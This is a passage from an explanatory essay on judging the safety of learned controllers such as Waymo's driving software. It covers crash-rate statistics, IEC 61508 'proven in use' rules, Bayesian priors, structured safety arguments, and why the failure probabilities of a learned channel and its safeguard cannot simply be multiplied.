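The large margin also protects the public against bad updates. Waymo's injury crash rate would have to rise to 5.6 times its current level to match the benchmark. A cumulative-sum test designed for such a rise would detect it after about 2 million miles and eight injury crashes, which would take four days at the fleet's pace in early 2026. A smaller increase would take longer to detect but would still leave the cars safer than the average driver. Waymo says it approves each new release through a separate safety case, not on the crash record, and uses the crash data afterwards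 to check that the process works.

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not by itself mean that a car is safe. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

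A second objection is that a software release can give the same fault to 3,000 cars in a few weeks, whereas a person who misjudges a school bus is only one driver. The low average crash rate is little help in judging such a fault. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Cars with the school bus fault could still have that record, because children crossing in front of a stopped bus are a tiny share of the pedestrians a taxi meets. Austin's school district was concerned about those children, and its letter, quoted by GovTech, described a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road.

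The margin argument is convincing for common types of crash, which a large fleet has often enough to measure their rate. It does not work for rare situations in which a failure could kill several people. Serious-injury crashes are so infrequent that detecting a doubling would take about eight years at the fleet's current pace, and a fault that appears only around school buses might never double the total.

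Better public data would settle part of the dispute. IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location. With monthly mileage, outsiders could check whether the crash rate rose after a release. Finding another fault like the one involving school buses would also require data on how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, a closed lane or a dark signal, and how often they respond wrongly.

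## Whether standards and assessors accept such numbers

Waymo says it approves each release through a safety case, not on its crash record. Similarly, most of the main safety standards govern how engineers develop and check a system, and they allow operating evidence only under conditions that a learned controller can rarely meet.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for each safety function, using the bands given earlier, but it handles software mainly through the development process. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that software takes on the integrity level of the function it serves. The standard recommends development methods for that level but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate how reliable the software is. Ladkin and Littlewood object that a function cannot meet its target unless its software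 is reliable enough, so engineers should routinely demonstrate that it is. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

Annex D of Part 7 of the standard does give guidelines for estimating the reliability of existing software from its operating record. It uses the failure-free formula from the section on operation. For a continuously operating function at level 3, the formula requires 30 million hours without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. Ladkin (2016), in a talk with the same title as the joint paper, agrees with the annex that only people competent in statistics should use it. The annex also says the approach particularly suits operating systems and compilers, advice he calls "woefully misleading". He thinks the approach works for a reactor shutdown function that must succeed 999 times in 1,000, but not for an airliner's flight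 controls.

IEC, which publishes the standard, has rewritten the annex for a third edition. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Carmakers work to a separate family of standards, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and how well someone could control it. The ratings set an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how rigorous the development must be.

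ISO 21448 covers failures that occur even when every component works as designed, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. It calls for verification and validation before release and further safety activities during operation. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a growing trend towards standards that set objectives but let developers choose how to show they have met them.

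For AI in other safety functions, the main document so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It describes risks and methods for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, is still in development. It will set requirements for the same three uses, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Its third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project entry shows. BSI, the British standards body, has published the scope of a draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part. The draft extends to AI and refers readers to both TR 5469 and TS 22440.

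### Software that is "proven in use"

IEC 61508 also lets developers claim that existing software is "proven in use". Many companies want to make this claim because they sell equipment that has run reliably for years but lacks the development records now required. Ladkin illustrates their case with a lift in a mine shaft. In one version, an engineer says the lift's safety software has run for fifteen years without a failure. In the other, an engineer says the company rewrote all the old software because it lacked the right documents. The new documentation is perfect, but this is the new software's first trip. Most passengers would presumably prefer the lift with the old software.

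The evidence requirements are demanding, though. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) lists a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe from dangerous failures, recorded hours of use, proof that the new application is clearly comparable, and evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality. IEC guidance from 2005, reprinted by the manufacturer Omron, accepts earlier conditions of use that are "sufficiently close" to the new ones. If they differ at all, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

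For software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) is stricter. It allows proven-in-use claims only for safety integrity levels 1 and 2. The inputs must occur with the same relative frequency as in the earlier use, and the hardware and demand profile must be identical. IEC (2026), summarising the third edition under the same title, says the new text includes these requirements and extends them to levels 3 and 4.

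The table applies the main conditions to a driving policy that its developers retrain every week.

| Condition | Weekly retrained driving policy |
|---|---|
| The record belongs to the software that is now in use | Each retraining starts a new record |
| Engineers have documented the inputs, their order and their timing | Camera images hardly ever repeat, so engineers can document only types of input |
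| Inputs occur as often as before, relative to one another | A new city or season changes the frequencies, and so can the policy's own driving |
| The hardware is identical | Possible, if the cars keep the same computers and sensors |
| The log contains every failure | Likely for crashes, unlikely for pedestrians that the car never detected |

The first condition alone rules out almost any claim. A company running one policy on 1,000 robots day and night would accumulate 168,000 hours a week. Reaching level 1 for continuous operation at 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or twelve and a half days for this fleet, so a policy that changes every week could never reach it. If the company retrained every six months instead, each version could reach level 1 in its second week and level 2 after about 18 weeks, about two months before it was replaced, but level 3 would take more than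 three years.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the condition on inputs even more strictly. They consider a client who wants to claim level 3 for an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one input, and that exact sequence will almost certainly never recur. They conclude that the record is valid only if exactly the same inputs occur again. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. If the demands come from the same distribution, a random sample supports a bound on the pfd even if no demand ever repeats, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can predict how millions of others will vote. The weaker condition is fortunate for learned controllers, because camera inputs would never meet the stricter one, but it also means that an assessor can't check it by matching one log against another.

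### What a numerical claim assumes

A developer who wants an assessor to accept that a controller's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, has to defend four premises:

1. Failures follow from demands that arrive at random.
2. The assessor knows the operational profile well enough.
3. The policy stays fixed, or something limits the effect of its changes.
4. The assessor can state the prior evidence honestly.

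Random demands are not enough if the controller remembers earlier ones, because its response then also depends on its history. Restarting the computer may not clear that history. Ladkin and Littlewood describe how the Linux operating system leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers. They propose choosing a longer demand. A monitor that stores past readings to calculate how fast a temperature is rising has a memory, but each complete series of readings can count as one demand. Similarly, each trip can count as one demand on a driving policy, provided the software resets between trips. The premise is much harder to defend for an AI agent that carries notes from one job to the next, because it has no such reset.

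The profile is hard to know because a log may omit something the software depends on. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developers insisted that their software did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. In another of their examples, a rare combination of inputs puts a program into maintenance mode, in which it no longer performs its critical function. The old record does not include that combination, so a new user whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that do not appear in the record.

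Counting unfamiliar demands as failures, as in the tram example, is a partial reply, because it works only if the assessor knows such inputs exist. Deliberately disturbing things the software supposedly ignores, as the assessors did with the jammer, is a sensible way to look for such gaps, though it is more likely to find most of them in a fenced warehouse than on city streets.

Retraining undermines the third premise, and the standards deal with it mainly by requiring more checks. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing. Such tests should catch large mistakes, but an update that more than doubles the pfd can easily pass, as an earlier example showed. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Martyn, 2013) proposes that after any failure or change, an assessor should certify whether the safety case is still valid. If it is not, the owner would have to assure safety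 in some other way or withdraw the system. A policy retrained weekly would need 52 assessments a year, so the rule would push companies towards releasing changes in batches.

The prior is the easiest premise to abuse. In the road-testing example, starting with 90% confidence instead of 10% cut the required driving to about a seventh, so a company under pressure to launch has a reason to prefer 90%. Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can reply that the result depends on a few stated numbers, so a critic can repeat the calculation with different ones.

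An honestly stated figure of 90% would still need evidence from earlier systems, such as the share of software built to level 3 that later proved reliable enough for that level. Ladkin and Littlewood found few demonstrations of software reliability, so there is probably little such data. Compliance with IEC 61508 is a good reason for confidence, but nobody can readily say how much confidence it justifies.

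### Three views of what the number is for

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and at Warwick want numerical claims to err on the side of caution. Salako and Muhammad, of City St George's, ask which conservative claims an assessor can still justify when the operating logs are too coarse. Dong and colleagues, including Xingyu Zhao, who co-wrote the Warwick work on reusing winter evidence, argue that learned components make probabilistic claims more necessary because their behaviour appears less deterministic. They would base the target for the whole system on a principle, such as that it should be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI. Engineers would then derive a target for each component using fault trees, which show how component failures combine into accidents.

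Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software is designed and what it is meant to do.

Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, is the best-known advocate of treating a failure rate or pfd as one part of a structured safety argument. His comment that the San Francisco power cut revealed a failure of operational management suggests why. A pfd for a single car does not include the number of remote workers available to answer its requests, but a structured argument can cover staffing, maintenance and the infrastructure for releasing updates alongside the statistics.

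Bloomfield and colleagues build such arguments from claims, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a crash that contradicts it, or to doubt its support, such as a log in which reviewers may have missed failures.

An assessor can combine doubts of the second type with a statistical result. Suppose the analysis gives 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 if the log is complete, and the assessor is 90% sure that it is. The overall confidence could be as low as 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic. In many situations, they expect assessors to deal with each defeater in turn and then describe their confidence in words such as "adequate". Nobody can compare "adequate" with a target of 1 in 10,000, though it may be an honest description.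 A structured argument therefore works best when it includes both the number and the doubts that the statistics leave out.

A third approach limits what anyone may claim for the learned part and relies on a simpler safeguard to meet the demanding target. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad assess is the "checker" of a learned "doer" in such a design, and a fallback brings the car to a safe state if necessary. TR 5469 also covers this approach. The safeguard can stay the same while the learned part changes, so the evidence for it stays valid longer. Engineers can also verify it more thoroughly, provided it really is simple. A light barrier that stops a robot when someone enters its cell is simple, but a safeguard that has to recognise pedestrians in a busy street may itself need a learned component.

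### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an accident happens only if a learned channel and its safeguard both fail on the same demand. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their pfds, so pfds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 give 1 in 10 million. But the same demands may be difficult for both. In the table, both use cameras, and low sun makes each more likely to fail.

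| Condition | Share of demands | Learned channel fails | Safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0000025% |
| Low sun | 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| All demands | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The channels fail independently within each condition, and each has exactly the pfd that the developer claimed. Yet they fail together 250 times as often as the multiplication predicts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two channels' failure probabilities in condition i, and Pᵢ is that condition's share of demands, then

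probability that both fail = Σ Pᵢ · aᵢ · bᵢ = a · b + covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ

where a and b are the overall pfds. The covariance is positive when the same conditions are hard for both channels. Here it accounts for almost the entire result.

The relevant figure is the safeguard's miss rate when the learned channel has already failed. The safeguard misses 1 in 10,000 demands overall, but 1 in 40 of those on which the learned channel fails, because half of those failures occur in low sun. A long test on ordinary driving would measure the overall rate precisely but reveal little about the rate after the learned channel fails.

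As with redundant programs, measuring the second figure directly saves no testing. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, an assessor would need to see the safeguard catch 30,000 failures of the learned channel without missing any, which would take 30 million demands.

Different sensors can reduce the overlap. If the safeguard used radar and failed on 1 in 10,000 demands whatever the light, multiplying the failure probabilities would give the correct result in this example. But the engineers would have removed only the shared weakness they knew about. Ladkin cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, in which a software routine raised an unhandled error on every channel because one input took values outside previous experience. The extra channels did not help because they all received that input. The third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements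 on such common-cause failures, according to IEC's summary of the standard's second part.

Multiplication can be valid if engineers make a different claim about the safeguard. Instead of its pfd, they estimate the chance that it has any design fault at all. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100. Even if a faulty safeguard failed every time the learned channel did, the expected probability that both fail would be at most

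(1/1,000) × (1/100) = 1 in 100,000

This works because a safeguard without faults handles every demand correctly, including those the learned channel fails on. The engineers' uncertainty about one channel must still be independent of their uncertainty about the other. If both teams worked from the same mistaken requirements, a fault in one channel would make a fault in the other more likely. Random hardware failures need a separate calculation.

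Without a claim about faultlessness or about how failures overlap, the assessor can rely only on the better of the two figures. The two channels cannot fail together more often than the safeguard fails, so the system's pfd is at most the safeguard's, 1 in 10,000. The learned channel then gets no credit, and the safeguard has to meet the target alone.

This limit is particularly useful for a policy that changes. Even if an update made the learned channel fail on every demand, the system would still fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, provided the update did not give the safeguard harder situations to handle. Engineers would therefore have to test the safeguard on the most difficult situations that any permitted policy could create, or restrict speed and following distance so that no update could make the situations harder.
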